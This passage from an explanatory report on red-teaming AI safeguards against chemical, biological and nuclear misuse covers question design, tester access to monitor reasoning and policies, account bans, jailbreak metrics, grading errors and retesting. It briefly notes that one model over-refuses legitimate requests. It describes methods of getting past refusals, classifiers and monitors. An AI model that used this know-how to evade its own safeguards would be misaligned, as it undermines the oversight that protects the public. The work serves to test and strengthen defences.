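Once the team has chosen an attacker, it needs a claim that an attack could disprove. The AI Security Institute suggests starting from the developer's own rules. If the usage policy forbids a certain use of the model, the safeguards must prevent that use. This requirement is still too vague to test. A red team can check a more specific claim, such as "The student, with one ordinary account and 100 hours, will not get accurate and detailed answers to more than 5 of these 20 questions." If the team gets eight such answers in 60 hours, the claim is false.

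The claim also has to cover the right kind of safeguard. The institute distinguishes system safeguards, which limit what someone can do with the model, from access safeguards, which keep certain people from using it. A red team with an ordinary account can test refusals and classifiers, but not whether an impostor could pass the vetting for a biology programme and receive an account with looser restrictions. To test that, someone has to apply under a false identity or try to misuse an approved account. The institute's principles do not cover model theft, which requires a different kind of security test.

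A good claim lets the red team measure the effort an attack takes as well as record a pass or fail. In separate work, the AI Security Institute describes how a hypothetical developer could estimate the effort an attacker needs to evade the safeguards, and use that estimate to calculate how far the safeguards reduce misuse. The red team therefore has to record its hours, attempts and failures from the first day, because it can't reconstruct them reliably afterwards.

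### Writing the questions

A safeguard test needs questions that the developer clearly intends to block, and few of the thousands of biology questions in existing capability tests meet that requirement. The VCT, for example, has 322 questions written by virologists with doctorates to measure practical knowledge of virology laboratory work. A working virologist could have good reason to ask many of them, so a model that answers has not necessarily failed.

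NIST sorts chemical and biological help by how much legitimate use it has. Summarising literature and planning experiments have many legitimate uses and some potential for misuse. Laboratory troubleshooting is also valuable but could do much more harm if misused. Help with spreading a harmful agent, or with evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, has almost no legitimate use. A specialist who wants plainly harmful questions will take most of them from this last group.

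SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a question set divided in a similar way. Models should refuse some of the prompts no matter who asks. Another 149 concern dual-use research, and models should answer them only for verified researchers. The remaining 144 are harmless, though some touch on risky subjects, and models should always answer them. These harmless prompts test for over-refusal, because a model that refused everything would still get a perfect score on the dangerous ones. For the dual-use prompts, testers have to record what kind of account they used, because the same answer can be correct for one user and a failure for another.

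A question about a harmful subject can be safe to store if the danger lies in the answer. Everyone in a field may know that a certain step is difficult, so asking for help with it reveals nothing new. But a question can itself be dangerous if it names an unusual material or connects two methods that nobody has publicly connected. NIST lists newly identified routes to harm, detailed scenarios and information about specific pathogens as things developers may want to share only with a small group. Question writers can keep to routes that people already discuss openly, leave out quantities and conditions, and ask about one step without describing the steps around it. However, the test then doesn't check whether the safeguards detect the least known routes, which may be the most dangerous.

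At least one other specialist should review each question before the team uses it. The reviewer checks that a correct answer would help an attacker, that graders could recognise one, and that the wording reveals nothing sensitive. NIST recommends drawing on people with scientific and security expertise. A virologist may not realise that a government considers a detail sensitive, while a security official may think a detail is sensitive when it is already in textbooks. Export controls and US rules on dual-use research can also restrict what the team may send and to whom.

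Harmless substitutes are less useful in safeguard tests than in capability tests. In a capability test, a team can find out whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus by asking for help with a harmless one that requires the same techniques. In a safeguard test, the classifiers may let that request through because the virus is harmless, and the team learns nothing about how they would treat the dangerous one. The developer could temporarily add the harmless virus to the list of blocked subjects, but the red team would then be attacking a slightly different classifier. NIST advises that any substitute task be at least as easy as the real one, including any difficulty the safeguards add. A team that fails at an easier task would probably fail at the real one too.

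Harmful requests are harder to distinguish from legitimate ones in chemistry than in biology. Few people outside specialised laboratories need to grow or alter a dangerous pathogen, so a request for help with it is already unusual. But industry makes, ships and stores toxic chemicals in bulk, and factory workers, farmers, firefighters and teachers have everyday reasons to ask how these chemicals react and what makes them dangerous. The facts that help a worker prevent an accidental release could also help someone release a chemical deliberately. The overlap with legitimate work is even larger if a test includes explosives, as FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) does.

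Question writers can deal with this by stating a harmful purpose, but that makes the question easy for a classifier to catch, and a real attacker would leave the purpose out. Writers can also ask only about substances with few civilian uses, but the test would then miss the deliberate release of an industrial chemical, which Gupta and colleagues count as a chemical attack. A chemistry test probably needs both obvious and ambiguous cases, scored separately, so that good results on the obvious ones don't hide poor results on the ambiguous ones.

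### How much of the system the testers see

A tester who has only the public interface faces the same obstacles as a real attacker. If she gets past them, she has found a weakness that an outsider could use. If she fails, the developer learns less, because she may not know which safeguard stopped her or how close she came. She is also weaker than a real attacker in some ways, because an attacker may have months and can keep opening new accounts.

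OpenAI gave AISI much more than this when the institute began testing the company's biological safeguards, including those of ChatGPT Agent, in May 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policy guidance on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the company's monitoring models. OpenAI also switched off some safeguards so that the testers could examine others in isolation. The company noted that real attackers would not have these advantages, so AISI could find failures that a malicious user would be much less likely to reach.

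Switching off the classifiers shows how well the model's own refusals work. If an attack then gets a dangerous answer, the team has found a weakness in the refusal training, but it does not yet know whether the complete product would have let the answer through. The team can also put a helpful-only model behind working classifiers to see what the classifiers catch when the model never refuses. In both cases the testers have an easier task than a real attacker, who has to get past every layer with the same attack, because the wording that gets the model to answer may also trigger the classifier.

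The AI Security Institute says that testing all safeguards at once is often impractical, and describes how to test the components separately and combine the results. The developer can multiply the components' failure rates only if the components fail independently, like the two stages in the earlier example. The developer could test this by trying a few attacks on the complete system, using the methods that worked on its parts.

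A monitor that is a language model may write out its reasoning before it blocks an answer. An outsider sees only that the answer stopped, but a tester who can read the reasoning learns what the monitor flagged and what it missed, so she can improve an attack in a few attempts instead of guessing. OpenAI gave AISI this reasoning to help it find weaknesses more efficiently. The reasoning also shows the developer whether the monitor failed to detect harmful content or detected it but misclassified it.

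The policy text shows testers what the developer has decided to block. A biosecurity specialist can read it and notice that a dangerous subject is missing before anyone sends a prompt. An attacker has to find such gaps by trial and error, and each attempt may get the account flagged. Testers can also use the policy to tell whether a failure occurred because the classifier didn't follow the policy or because the policy had a gap. The developer would retrain the classifier in the first case and rewrite the policy in the second.

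Giving testers more access changes what a result means. If experienced testers can read the policy and the monitor's reasoning and still fail, the developer has good evidence that an outsider would fail too. If they succeed, the developer has found a weakness but does not know whether an outsider could exploit it. NIST recommends finding the minimum access the red team needs to reach its goal. After a success with full access, the testers could repeat the attack without seeing the monitor's reasoning, then without the policy either, and finally through the public interface with all safeguards switched on.

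An attack that required inside knowledge can still be a threat, because that knowledge can leak and because, once a tester has found an attack, another person may be able to use it without understanding how she found it. If the attack works from an ordinary account, it is a weakness in the product even if discovering it took privileged access. NIST tells developers to take into account what may become public about ways around their safeguards.

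### Time, account bans and the version under test

No developer can give a red team as much time as a patient attacker might take. NIST recommends comparing the team's time, expertise and resources with the attacker's, and making up for any shortfall with better access, more resources or an easier task. If the student in the earlier example has six months and the developer has two weeks, the developer could employ ten testers, who would have 20 working weeks between them compared with the student's 26. Ten people working in parallel cannot learn from months of their own failures, although they may know far more about jailbreaks, and nobody has a reliable way to convert their working time into the student's. NIST suggests leaving a margin of safety between the risk a developer estimates before release and the risk it anticipates in the real world, partly because attackers go on learning after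 release.

A tester who attacks a model all day will raise many flags, and the test ends early if the developer bans her account. In its work with AISI, OpenAI disabled the system that bans accounts. NIST suggests that developers consider waiving their terms of service and legal liability for red teams. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) tested only models covered by a suitable licence or institutional authorisation.

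The developer can turn off bans and still record the flags. Suppose a tester raises 300 flags before she finds a universal jailbreak, and the developer would normally ban an account after 20. A real attacker working the same way would use up 15 accounts, and the developer might notice that they belonged together. OpenAI similarly argues that, towards the end of the most intensive period of testing, finding a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and raised many flags, so it would probably have noticed a real attacker and eventually banned the account.

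That argument applies to people who develop their attacks on the live product. Someone who practised on another company's model, or copied a finished jailbreak, would raise far fewer flags. The red team should therefore report the flags raised while developing an attack separately from those raised when using the finished one. If the finished attack raises no flags, bans will do little to stop people who copy it.

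The team also has to know which version it is attacking. Developers may keep training the model and adjusting the classifiers until shortly before release, so the public may get a version that no red team has tested. A new model may be better at following disguised requests, and a classifier with a higher blocking threshold may let through an attack it used to stop. The team should record the versions of the model and classifiers, the thresholds, and whether it used the app or the API. If the developer adds safeguards in response to a test, NIST recommends that the developer consider another round of red teaming with them in place.

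Testing the released product avoids this mismatch but may come too late to protect the first users. In a cybersecurity test of ChatGPT Agent, CAISI studied the system's structure through early access, then attacked the product after release and found two new vulnerabilities. A developer that wants the results before release can freeze the system for the final round of testing, or list every later change and explain why the results should still hold.

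### Who takes part and who sees the answers

AISI's team for the OpenAI tests combined specialists in red teaming and biosecurity. A jailbreak specialist may mistake a long, confident answer for success even though a crucial step is wrong. A biologist can see the error but, working alone, might give up after a few polite refusals. When they work together, the biologist can say which part of an answer is still missing, and the jailbreak specialist can concentrate on getting it.

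The testers also need a reason to succeed. NIST recommends choosing people who are independent of the developer and have no incentives that conflict with their task. A contractor who hopes for more work may hesitate to report an embarrassing failure just before a launch. The developer can reduce this problem by paying extra for successful attacks and agreeing in advance that the findings will go to someone outside the product team.

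Few firms have specialists in every CBRN field, so a developer can divide the work. Amazon has used separate contractors for biology and for radiological and nuclear risks. Gupta and colleagues also divided the grading in Amazon's study with Nemesys Insights. Technical specialists judged whether each step of an attack plan was accurate and complete, while operational specialists estimated the chance that security forces would stop the plot. Both groups estimated the chance of mass casualties. Dividing a safeguard test this way has a drawback, because one monitor may cover several fields. If the biology contractor finds a way past the monitor that also works on questions about radiation, somebody has to make sure that the other contractor tries it.

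A successful test produces text that the team would not want anyone else to have. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reports obtaining harmful content detailed enough to act on. The researchers planned to share it only on request, with other researchers and developers' safety teams. Before any release, they would notify the developers of the five open-weight models they had targeted. They also warned that people who review the output of automated attacks see much the same disturbing material as people who attack by hand, and that a study's design should allow for this.

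The handling rules should state where the team stores the answers, who can open them and when to delete them. They should also cover the grading tools. That study used Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to judge the answers, and a team that grades with another company's hosted model has to send dangerous text to that company's servers. Bug bounty participants also accept confidentiality terms. A contractor's staff need the same rules on their own machines, because the developer's secure storage doesn't protect notes that a tester keeps on a laptop.

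When redacting answers, a team should consider how someone might combine several pieces of information to cause harm, as NIST advises. Twenty answers about successive steps could form a usable procedure, even if each seems harmless on its own. The team can give most of the company a report with the subject, the type of attack and the grade, and keep the answers in a version that only a few people may open. It has to keep at least some of the original exchanges after the test, because the developer may need them to retrain a classifier and check that the fix works, and a later grader may need them to settle a dispute about whether an answer was dangerous.

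### Why nuclear testing needs a government

Nuclear weapons pose an extra difficulty because US law keeps much of the knowledge behind them secret. A company's staff cannot check a model's answer about weapon design against classified facts they are not allowed to see. A government physicist who knows the facts may be unable to tell them whether the answer is right, because even a yes or no could reveal a secret. Graders therefore need security clearance and a secure place to work. NIST envisages government agencies examining the most sensitive misuse risks in classified settings and giving developers context about threats that the developers cannot assess themselves.

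Anthropic has worked in this way since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear warheads. The agency's specialists tested Claude in a top-secret computing environment, so they could use what they knew without passing it to the company. The two organisations later developed a classifier to distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear technology from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or history. To help build it, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that was controlled but not classified, so the company's engineers could work with it. Outsiders have little chance of checking the results because the most revealing questions and answers have to stay secret.

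A company without such help can still test the parts of the problem that are not secret. The nuclear scenario that Gupta and colleagues used covered getting resources, transporting them and crossing an international border. Unlike their chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, it had no production step. A test with this scope can be useful, because smuggling nuclear material is a real danger, but it does not show whether the model would help someone design a weapon. A developer that reports a reassuring result for "nuclear" risk should say whether it tested weapon design, acquisition and transport, or both.

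### Signs of a badly prepared test

A reader can often recognise a weak test from a short public summary, for example because it defines success vaguely. In Anthropic's 2025 bug bounty, some attackers got answers to part of the question set. Sharma and colleagues had defined a universal jailbreak, so readers could see that these attackers had not achieved one. If the researchers had promised only to find out whether the safeguards were "robust", readers could reasonably have disagreed about whether the safeguards had passed.

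Access limited to a few days is another warning sign. Each of the four people who completed all eight levels of Anthropic's public challenge spent an estimated 33 hours or more on it. At that pace, a single tester with three eight-hour days would run out of time and could truthfully report finding no universal jailbreak. Professionals with good tools may work much faster, so a short test that finds a serious weakness is still informative. If it finds nothing, the result supports claims only about attackers who give up just as quickly.

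The summary should also identify the version that the team attacked. "External experts tested an early version of the model" could mean that they tested the final safeguards on a nearly finished model, or that they tested classifiers the developer later replaced. Unless the developer lists what changed between the test and the release, readers cannot tell whether the result applies to the released product.

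## Running the attacks and grading the answers

Once the questions are written and access is agreed, a red team can attack the system by hand, use software to search for attacks, or replay a fixed set of prompts. A grader then decides which answers count as successes for the attacker. Strict and lenient graders can reach very different verdicts on the same system.

### Human experts, automated attackers and fixed test sets

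Human experts can read a refusal, guess which safeguard caused it and adjust their next attempt. They can also recognise weaknesses that nobody planned to test. But their time is expensive, and they can try relatively few attacks. The four people who completed Anthropic's public challenge needed about 50 hours each. Manual tests are also hard to repeat, because another expert might take a different approach or give up.

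Software can try far more attacks than people can. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September with what was then its most capable released model. The card reports that one measured part of the automated testing of Astra's biological and cyber safeguards took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on A100 graphics chips or their equivalent. At an illustrative price of $1 an hour, that would cost $200,000, and the estimate excludes the computing used by the models that wrote the attacks. The automated searches also used Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal policies, which outsiders cannot see. The new jailbreaks that OpenAI describes from these searches were in the cyber domain, where they produced help with developing software exploits.

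An automated search keeps the attacks its grader scores highly. If the grader scores confident-sounding nonsense as dangerous help, the search will find attacks that produce such nonsense. A human expert with relevant training would notice this after reading a few answers.

Fixed test sets are cheap, and a team can compare two models by running the same set on both. SecureBio did this with BioTIER, its set of biology prompts. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. These were direct requests with no jailbreak, so the results show whether the safeguards cover the right subjects but are weak evidence of how well they withstand an attacker.

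A fixed set of jailbreaks does test that, but it goes out of date, and its results depend heavily on how the team chose the prompts. OpenAI used attacker models to write prompts that would get past its earlier models, then ran the prompts on several models with the production classifiers off. In the high-risk biology category, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8% of the attacks and Astra resisted 97.3%. Astra is probably much more robust, but the comparison exaggerates the gain because OpenAI designed the prompts to beat models like Sol. To check that Astra had not just learned to spot familiar attacks, OpenAI generated half of the prompts with an attacker model that it had not used to produce training data.

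The same test shows why a developer has to test every model it releases. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family as Astra, resisted 85.8% of the high-risk biology attacks, and the still cheaper GPT-6 Luna resisted 73.8%. OpenAI suspects that some of Luna's higher scores on its jailbreak tests reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. Developers therefore need to report an over-refusal score alongside each robustness score.

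### Four measures of robustness

The simplest measure is the success rate, the share of attempts that get a harmful answer, but it can be the same for a minor weakness and a serious one. Suppose a team tries 100 attacks on each of 20 questions and gets 20 harmful answers from the 2,000 attempts, a success rate of 1%. Those answers could come from 20 different attacks that each worked on one question, which would be of little use to someone with a long project. All 20 could instead come from one attack that worked on every question, which would be a universal jailbreak. The team should therefore report the success rate of each attack as well as the average.

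A second measure is whether an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. OpenAI uses it for automated attackers that hold a conversation with the model and adjust to its replies. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the n attempts allowed. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 1% chance per attempt becomes about 10% over 10 attempts and 63% over 100.

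Real attempts are rarely independent. A model may always refuse one request and always answer another, in which case repetition doesn't help the attacker. The measure also ignores account bans, which may stop an attacker long before the hundredth attempt. Still, repetition alone sometimes works. FAR.AI, the non-profit behind the *AI Security Leaderboard*, put its harmful requests to four models ten times each without any jailbreak. xAI's Grok 4.5 gave detailed help at least once on 7 of the 36 technical requests about radiological and nuclear threats, while the other three models never did.

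Developers often want to know how many hours a skilled person needs to find a universal jailbreak, and AISI has used this measure to compare successive models. The main difficulty is how to count testers who fail. Suppose two of five testers succeed, after 20 and 40 hours, and the other three give up after 60 hours each. The successful testers took 30 hours on average, but the group spent 240 hours to find two jailbreaks, or 120 hours per jailbreak. Reporting only the 30-hour average makes the system look four times easier to break.

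Cost per jailbreak suits automated attacks because a team can add up what it paid to query the model. The figure usually leaves out the wages of the people who built the attack software. It also depends on the developer's prices, so a price cut makes a jailbreak cheaper to find even if the safeguards have not changed.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

In July 2026 FAR.AI compared leading models from four companies using the last of these measures and a count of universal jailbreaks. Its testers attacked Grok 4.5, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through the companies' paid APIs, so each model had whatever protections its company applied there.

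The *AI Security Leaderboard* uses 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests that are dangerous even without a stated motive, and two specialists reviewed each of these. The other half are less technical and more openly harmful. FAR.AI took 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The study left out methods that adapt an attack to the model's replies. These methods are often stronger but cost much more to run.

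Trying every attack on every request and every model would have taken 2.16 million attempts. FAR.AI saved most of that with three stages, which it applied separately to each combination of attack, model and domain:

1. The testers tried each attack on 8 requests from the domain and kept it if it worked on at least half. Across the four models, this stage took 240,000 attempts.
2. They tried the surviving attacks on 24 new requests from the domain, again with a cut-off of 50%.
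3. They ran the attacks that were left on all 72 requests in the domain. An attack that worked on at least 75% of them, or 54 requests, counted as a universal jailbreak.

The first stage rejects few strong attacks by chance because its cut-off is low. An attack that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of working on at least four out of eight.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one at random |
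|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 (lower bound) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 (lower bound) |

The totals include the cyber domain. An attack counts once if it is universal in at least one of the five domains, even if it works in several. Some of the 448 may work only on requests about hacking, and others only on requests about explosives, so the totals are not a count of CBRN jailbreaks. They are also not a count of separate weaknesses, because many of the attacks share components. A developer that fixed one weakness might stop dozens of attacks.

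Biology was the best-protected domain. Random search found no universal jailbreak for it on any of the four models. The expert's attacks produced none on Grok 4.5 either, although they had produced ten on Grok 4.3. A likely reason is that all four companies block most biology requests before the model starts to answer. When FAR.AI sent its requests without a jailbreak, each company's system blocked at least 80% of the biology requests this way. Gemini's blocked none of those about explosives or radiological and nuclear threats. This is more evidence that developers have focused on biology and protected other fields less.

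That explanation fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well. Its system stopped fewer than 3% of the chemical requests before the model answered, and at most 20% of the radiological and nuclear ones, yet no attack was universal in either domain. Most of the protection there must have come from the model's own refusals or from checks on its answers. The same model resisted only 5.8% of biology attacks in OpenAI's fixed test, but OpenAI had switched off the production classifiers and picked prompts that were meant to succeed. FAR.AI attacked the complete product with prompts that it had not tailored to any model.

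The study also compares human judgement with random search more directly than most tests do, because both drew on the same techniques. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. However, ranking the ten combinations of these two models and five domains by success rate gives nearly the same order for the expert and the random search, with a rank correlation of 0.93. A developer could therefore use random search to learn which domain is weakest, but random search would badly underestimate how often a skilled person gets through.

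The $58 and $278 are averages, but an attacker needs only one jailbreak. FAR.AI also estimated the cost to an attacker who tests each random attack on eight requests, confirms the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first that passes. This attacker would pay between $102 for chemistry and $206 for cyber on Grok 4.5, and between $307 and $581 for the same two domains on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who skipped the eight-request test would pay up to $954 on Grok and $6,200 on Gemini. The models ranked in the same order under every method, but the gap between them changed. Without the eight-request test, breaking Gemini's cyber safeguards would cost almost half as much as the lower bound for the two strongest models. All these estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

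### What it means to find nothing

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each withstood all 1,000 random attacks, but the sample could have missed a small share of attacks that work. FAR.AI uses the Wilson method to calculate a confidence interval for that share. When none of n sampled attacks succeeds, the interval's upper limit is z²/(n + z²), where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With n = 1,000, the limit is 3.84/1,003.84, or about 0.38%, so the result is compatible with nearly 4 working attacks in every 1,000.

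FAR.AI calculates that its techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations, and 0.38% of 100 million is 380,000. The true number may well be zero, but 1,000 attempts are too few to establish that.

The limit applies only to attacks drawn at random from that pool, not to techniques outside it or methods that adapt to the model's replies. The 500 expert-chosen attacks do not narrow the limit in any simple way, because they reflect one person's experience and are not a random sample. FAR.AI says that passing its test does not guarantee a secure model.

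The result is still quite informative, because the same attacks worked hundreds of times on other models. When a red team finds nothing on any system, its attacks may have been too weak. The successes against Grok and Gemini rule that out here, and any red team could check its own attacks by including a weaker model in its tests.

FAR.AI calculated the lower bound of $14,200 in a similar way. It found no jailbreaks, so it could not divide its spending by the number found and used the "rule of three" instead. Under this rule, if none of n attacks works, the true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 1,000 attacks, that is at most three successes, so an attacker drawing from the same pool would have to try at least 333 attacks on average to find one that works. FAR.AI multiplied this number by the cost of testing each attack.

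The bound therefore depends on how long the team searched. If FAR.AI had tried 3,000 random attacks and found nothing, the bound would have been about three times as high, with no change to the safeguards. The figure is the same for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it cannot show which is harder to break. It is also the same for biology on Grok and Gemini. An attacker with a better method might pay much less, and one who copied a finished jailbreak would pay almost nothing.

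The same reasoning applies to hours of human work. Bounty hunters spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version of Anthropic's improved classifiers without getting detailed answers to all eight questions. By the rule of three, getting them would take at least 580 hours on average. This estimate applies only to attackers of similar skill, and it assumes a constant chance of success per hour, which is doubtful because people learn as they go.

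### How grading errors change the result

FAR.AI's attacks produced too many answers for people to read, so a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded them. It scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how fully the answer complied, how closely it kept to the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer counted as a success only if it scored at least 0.75 on each of the first two measures and at least 0.5 on the third.

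To check the grader, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand. A second person labelled a fifth of the answers and usually agreed with the first. The grader's verdicts differed from the human labels on 84 answers, which reviewers then judged again without knowing either verdict. By the final count, 246 of the 600 answers were true successes for the attacker, and the grader had missed 58 of them (23.6%). It had wrongly flagged 8 of the other 354 (2.3%). The real error rates could be higher, because the reviewers rechecked only the disagreements and so could not correct mistakes that the grader and the first labeller shared.

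The grader missed many more successes than it invented, so it tended to make attacks look weaker than they were. Suppose an attack truly works on 80% of requests. If the error rates hold evenly across all attacks and requests, the grader will recognise 76.4% of the successes and wrongly add 2.3% of the failures:

0.80 × 0.764 + 0.20 × 0.023 ≈ 0.62

The attack would score about 62% and miss the 75% cut-off, although it works often enough to count. To score 75%, it would have to work on about 98% of requests. FAR.AI's 75% cut-off may therefore have been much stricter in practice, and the totals for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. An attack that scored 62% would usually pass the first two stages, so a developer should look at the attacks that failed only in the last stage as well as the final count.

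In biology, the grader missed 20 of 60 true successes and counted none of the 20 failures as successes. Ten biology attacks still counted as universal on Grok 4.3, which would be impossible if the grader missed a third of successes for every attack, because even an attack that worked on every request would score only 67%. Either the true miss rate is lower than this small sample suggests, or the misses are concentrated in certain kinds of answer. In both cases, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in other domains.

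The error rates also may not apply to the models in the headline results. The 600 answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and only Gemini was among the final four. FAR.AI argues that grading errors do not affect the comparison between models because the rates are similar across them. The miss rates for Gemini and Grok, 24.7% and 23.0%, support this well for those two models. But the sample contained no true successes from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so nobody knows how often the grader would miss a harmful answer from a Claude or GPT model.

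False alarms matter more when a model is robust. The grader flagged 2 of the 100 answers from GPT-5.5, and both flags were wrong. A team that relied on the grader alone would have reported a 2% success rate when the labellers found no successes. People should spend most of their checking time on answers the grader rejected if the model is weak, but they can read everything it flagged if the model is robust.

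Two graders can also disagree because they define failure differently. On SecureBio's BioTIER, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the biology requests that it should have refused. In FAR.AI's test without jailbreaks, the same model gave no harmful answer to any of 72 biology requests, even with ten tries at each. The two tests used different requests, but they also graded the answers differently. BioTIER counts any answer that deals with the substance of the request as a failure, while FAR.AI counted only specific and detailed help. SecureBio has pointed out that the answers it counts as failures vary in how much risk they carry. Readers who see only one of the two results could form opposite views of the model, depending on which one they see.

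### Whether a jailbroken answer is still useful

None of FAR.AI's three scores measures whether an answer is correct. Accuracy matters because an attack can also make a model's answers worse, as two jailbreaks did with Claude Opus 4. If jailbroken models usually gave bad advice, a successful jailbreak would be less dangerous than it looked.

This is hard to test with real weapons questions. The grader needs rare expertise, and also has to know how good the answer would have been without the jailbreak. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round both problems by using questions with known answers. They instructed or trained models to refuse ordinary mathematics and multiple-choice biology questions, broke the refusals with eight kinds of attack, and counted the correct answers. In a further test, they reworded mathematics problems so that they sounded dangerous and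 a model's existing safety training would refuse them. They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that the model loses:

tax = (B − J) / B

Here B is the model's accuracy before refusal training, and J is its accuracy on the questions it answers under attack. If B is 80% and J is 60%, the tax is 25%.

The worst attack reduced a model's accuracy in mathematics by 92%. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school problems, so a loss of that size would leave it solving fewer than one in ten. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy. There was no clear link between how often an attack got an answer and how good the answers were, so developers cannot tell from the success rate alone which attacks to worry about. Larger versions of Llama did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones, so the researchers concluded that greater capability does not reduce the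 loss.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) came to the opposite conclusion in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested them on five sets of biology and other science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from bug bounty participants and professional red teams. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the models, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Under the strongest attack, which got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers on nearly all of a small set of harmful prompts, Opus at that setting lost only about 2% of its accuracy.

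The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The largest losses in the 2025 study came from attacks that reworded the question heavily, and a model may well fail a question whose meaning has shifted. Zhu and colleagues used attacks that software could apply by a fixed procedure, without another model rewriting the question. They also tested much newer models. The Llama models in the 2025 study differed in size but belonged to one generation, and even the largest may have been too weak to handle a complicated attack and a difficult question at once. In transcripts of the Claude models, the weaker ones often failed because they had not understood the disguised question.

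The newer study is the better guide to current models, but it covers only one company's models, and most of its 28 jailbreaks no longer get past that company's classifiers. The researchers also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score for each attack. A novice could not pick out the best result without already knowing the right answers, so the study may overstate what a beginner would get.

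Across all the models, jailbreaks still removed 21.8% of accuracy on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mainly needed recall. In an early experiment with a longer, multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average under some of the jailbreaks. Weapons work involves both recall and long chains of reasoning, so an attacker might get reliable facts but less reliable plans. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on any loss unless they have measured it for the particular model, jailbreak and task, and their results support this.

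Some developers already measure how much capability a model loses when it is jailbroken. Four private red-teaming organisations attacked Astra's safeguards before release. OpenAI judged the severity of each attack first by how much prohibited help it unlocked, and then by how much capability the model lost. For cyber attacks, OpenAI measures this loss with a benchmark that tests whether the model can still develop working exploits. None of the four organisations found a jailbreak that met these criteria, though this result depends on how large a loss OpenAI accepts before it stops treating an attack as serious.

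Biology has no equivalent, because no program can run a laboratory protocol to see whether it works, so specialists still have to read the answers. FAR.AI's labellers were red-teamers without scientific training in the five domains, who checked whether a technical answer was specific enough for an expert to assess, but not whether it was correct. The grader's lists of expected content have a related weakness, because FAR.AI compiled them from another language model's answers. An answer that repeated that model's mistakes would score well, and a correct answer that took a different approach might score badly. Multiple-choice tests can't replace expert review either, because choosing the right option is easier than writing a procedure in which one wrong quantity can ruin the result.

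Specialists cannot read every answer, so the team has to give them a sample. It should include answers the automated grader accepted, answers it rejected, and some from a helpful-only model for comparison, all without labels. At least two specialists should grade each answer, because they can disagree. The experts who reviewed FAR.AI's requests, for example, often disagreed about whether those on chemistry and explosives were clearly harmful.

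Suppose specialists read 60 of 300 successful answers and find serious errors in 15. The team can then estimate that a quarter of all 300 have serious errors, with a 95% interval from about 16% to 37%. A trained chemist might spot and correct the errors, but a novice would not know which answers were wrong.

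## Fixing and retesting before release

After the graders finish, the developer has a list of attacks that worked and, usually, a planned launch date. Its engineers have to repair the safeguards, check that the repairs hold, and test whether the repaired safeguards now block legitimate users. They also have to record the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after they fix the known vulnerabilities.

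### From a report to a closed case

When a tester reports a jailbreak, engineers first have to reproduce it. They need the complete exchange to do this, which is why OpenAI asked the outside teams attacking GPT-6 Astra to submit records of their attacks. A model can also respond differently to the same prompt, so a failed replay is weak evidence that the jailbreak doesn't work. If engineers closed each report after three failed replays, they would wrongly dismiss about a third of the jailbreaks that work 30% of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

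Next they judge how serious the attack is. Anthropic considers whether a jailbreak is already public, how many questions it works on, and how much of the model's ability it leaves intact. It also weighs how much work each possible fix would take and how the fix would affect legitimate users. By these criteria, a jailbreak that anyone can find with a web search and that leaves the answers accurate is the most urgent, while one that only its finder knows and that garbles most answers can wait.

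Attacks that defeat only some of the layers are harder to rank, because the remaining layers may still stop the answer. FAR.AI found three such partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours of testing ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. According to the product's system card, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure.

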